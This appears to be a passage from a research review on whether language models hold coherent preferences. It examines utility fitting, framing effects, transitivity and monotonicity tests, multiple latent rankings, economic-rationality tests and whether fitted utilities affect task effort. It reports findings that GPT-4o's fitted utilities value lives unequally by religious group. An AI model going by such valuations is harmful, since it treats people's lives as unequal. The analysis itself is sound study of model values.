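Utilities can correlate strongly and still imply very different trade-offs. One of the paper's most striking claims is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. To get such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each group,

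U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved. If two groups have the same a, one life in the second group is worth e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) lives in the first. The utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3. Suppose a is 0.5. A difference of 0.9 between the two values of b then gives a rate of e^1.8, or about 6 to 1, while a difference of 0.2 gives about 1.5 to 1. A change that is small on the utility scale can thus turn a shocking exchange rate into a mild one.

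Wording does change the measured exchange rates. The original question might compare 600 Christians being saved from a terminal illness with 500 Muslims being saved, without saying what happens to the other group. In an informal rerun with GPT-4o, each option also stated who would die, and the rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The two versions arguably describe different states of the world, since the original options could be read as two pieces of news that might both be true. The same dispute arose over the disease problem, whose options also left part of the outcome unstated. If the versions mean the same thing, GPT-4o violates invariance. If they don't, it may be consistent, but the original figures don't measure how it would trade one life against another.

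*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares what models state with what they choose, and one of its methods uses a problem closer to the disease problem. One version describes the result of a treatment programme as "100 individuals are saved", and the other as "200 individuals die". This tests invariance only if the model has the information that 300 people are ill.

### Better and worse versions of one outcome

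A good fit to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show that a model would treat new outcomes consistently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by writing three worse and three better versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes. For "A human is happy for ten minutes", these ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than any the person had known. The researchers compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. A series of seven fails the main test if the rate drops even once as the versions improve.

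MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, reports that when models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When models compared the versions with the fixed alternatives instead, only 59.5% of the series passed. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose "A human is happy" over saving an alligator less often than it chose mild happiness over saving the alligator.

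The test counts a drop from 50% to 48%, or from 90% to 80%, as a failure, although neither is a cycle in the model's majority choices. A cycle would require the model to choose the original over the alternative more than half the time and the better version over it less than half the time. But a model that never chose any of the seven versions would pass, because its rate would never drop. So 59.5% is not the share of a model's preferences that are coherent. The gap between the two figures still matters, because models that order degrees of happiness almost perfectly when asked about happiness often fail to keep to that order when the alternative is an alligator.

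### One noisy ranking or several

Pooling answers across conversations can also make a model's preferences look more stable than they are. Suppose a model ranks A over B over C in 60% of conversations and has the reverse ranking in the other 40%. It chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. Its majority choices are transitive, and a utility function predicts all of them, but a user has a 40% chance of meeting the opposite ranking. The choices between A and C reveal the mixture, because a model with a single ranking and the same amount of noise in every option would choose A over C about 69% of the time if it chose A over B and B over C 60% of the time each.

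Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns of this kind in seven open models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life, with 50 items of each kind. They were tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on any single ranking satisfy this when the noise is the same for every option. All seven models violated it by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

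Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several transitive rankings and answers from one of them at a time, much as Regenwetter's professor preferred different meeting places on different days of the week. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. Using this method, the researchers found about five rankings in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the moral dilemmas and one in Gemma 4's. On factual questions, the separate rankings look more like confusion than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

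Several rankings cannot fully explain the violations, because the violations were also significant where the method found only one ranking, as it did for Gemma 4 on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar data.

Their test also doesn't quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C is noisy, with a spread of 3. A then almost always beats B but beats C only 75% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages give a single ranking. However, the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time in that model, so the model cannot produce the cycle over the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

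### Budgets and gambles

Economists have given language models the same kind of budget problems that Choi and colleagues gave Dutch households. Mazeika and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT's economic rationality by Chen and colleagues among early experiments where models chose rationally in small, tightly constrained tasks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. The survey also points out that the theory assumes one agent facing explicit budgets, while these tests have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), choices that contradict each other can still get a perfect score of 1 on the consistency index if an alternative the agent passed over cost exactly the whole budget.

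*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios. OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B scored a perfect 1.000 on transitivity, and the lowest scorer, the small Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.957, so cycles were rare. But some models did not treat two identical portfolios alike. All the models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative appeal of the first two. An agent can violate this condition while ranking every pair of portfolios consistently. Despite the similar name, it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

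*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the independence axiom on models that reason before answering. It has a model choose between two lotteries, mixes a third lottery into both, and checks whether the choice changes. However, the prompt for this test and the continuity test includes an instruction to maximise money. Passing therefore shows that a model can apply a rule it was given, but its own preferences over risk might be quite different.

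Removing the instruction would create another problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods paper that uses language models as an illustration, cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's argument that incomplete preferences can explain Allais's choices without a violation of independence. A forced choice between lotteries that the chooser can't rank may look like a preference. An Allais pattern in a model's answers could therefore count against either completeness or independence. Offering slightly better versions of the lotteries would help show which axiom the model violates.

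### From answers to actions

Nearly all of this evidence consists of answers to separate questions. The model usually begins each question afresh, gives up nothing by answering and doesn't receive what it chooses. The coherence argument concerns agents that act repeatedly and keep the resulting gains and losses. A model might answer consistently because it has learned from its training text how people usually rank outcomes, and still act inconsistently when carrying out a task. Conversely, an agent that keeps a record of its choices might avoid contradictions that appear across separate conversations.

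Mazeika and colleagues tried to get closer to behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these were still stated choices rather than actions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its work. They fitted utilities to the answers of seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. For an imaginary competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving a number of lives. One prompt offered an outcome from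 the top third of the model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts without seeing the offers.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the text from the first prompt won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for the greatest effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
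| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. *do llms have desires*, a post about the experiment, adds that neither a larger difference in utility nor even the prospect of saving 1,000 people improved the texts.

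A reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful offers appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. That is a fair answer, but training might also explain the result. Developers train models to do good work for any user, so a model might have preferences about the outcomes without letting them affect how well it writes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives in ordinary writing tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks in which an agent must decide for itself what to pursue.

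### Does capability bring coherence?

*Utility Engineering* provides the main evidence that more capable models choose more consistently. Among the 23 models it tested, those with higher MMLU scores had fewer cycles in their preferences, utilities that fit their choices better, and smaller departures from expected utility. But developers also trained the larger and newer models differently, so capability may not be the cause. Ajayi and colleagues compared models within one family and found that consistency did not improve steadily with size. The table shows how many of the series of better and worse outcomes passed their test.

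| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the full-sized model in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than either of the larger ones without it. Later training seems to matter even more. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had only the initial stage of learning from text, scored 10.1%, while the finished GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 70.7% and 79.5% in its two settings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but it had written the versions of the outcomes, which may have given it an advantage.

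Results for the seven open models are also mixed. In the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two. For the jokes, Gemma 4 had about three rankings and Gemma 3 had one. Having a single ranking also doesn't necessarily indicate ability. For half-lives, Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several rankings, while models with no knowledge settle on a single uninformative one.

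On this evidence, more capable models tend to answer simple pairwise questions more consistently, and time to reason usually helps. This gives some support to the prediction, but hardly any to the mechanism behind it. In the coherence argument, agents become consistent because inconsistency leaves them worse off, but none of these studies traces a model's consistency to actual or expected losses. Learning to imitate people's considered judgments, or to give answers that human raters approve of, could produce the same trend.

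In the most direct test, an experimenter would give an agent a budget and a long task, infer its preferences from what it does, and then offer it trades like the dean's. If its preferences were cyclic, the experimenter could see whether it paid to make the trades, and whether it changed its preferences or adopted a rule such as Thornley's. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a language model. There also seems to be no published test in which the experimenter lets a model decline to choose, sweetens an option slightly, and follows the model's choices through a series of trades. Such a test would be needed to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference in an agent's actions.
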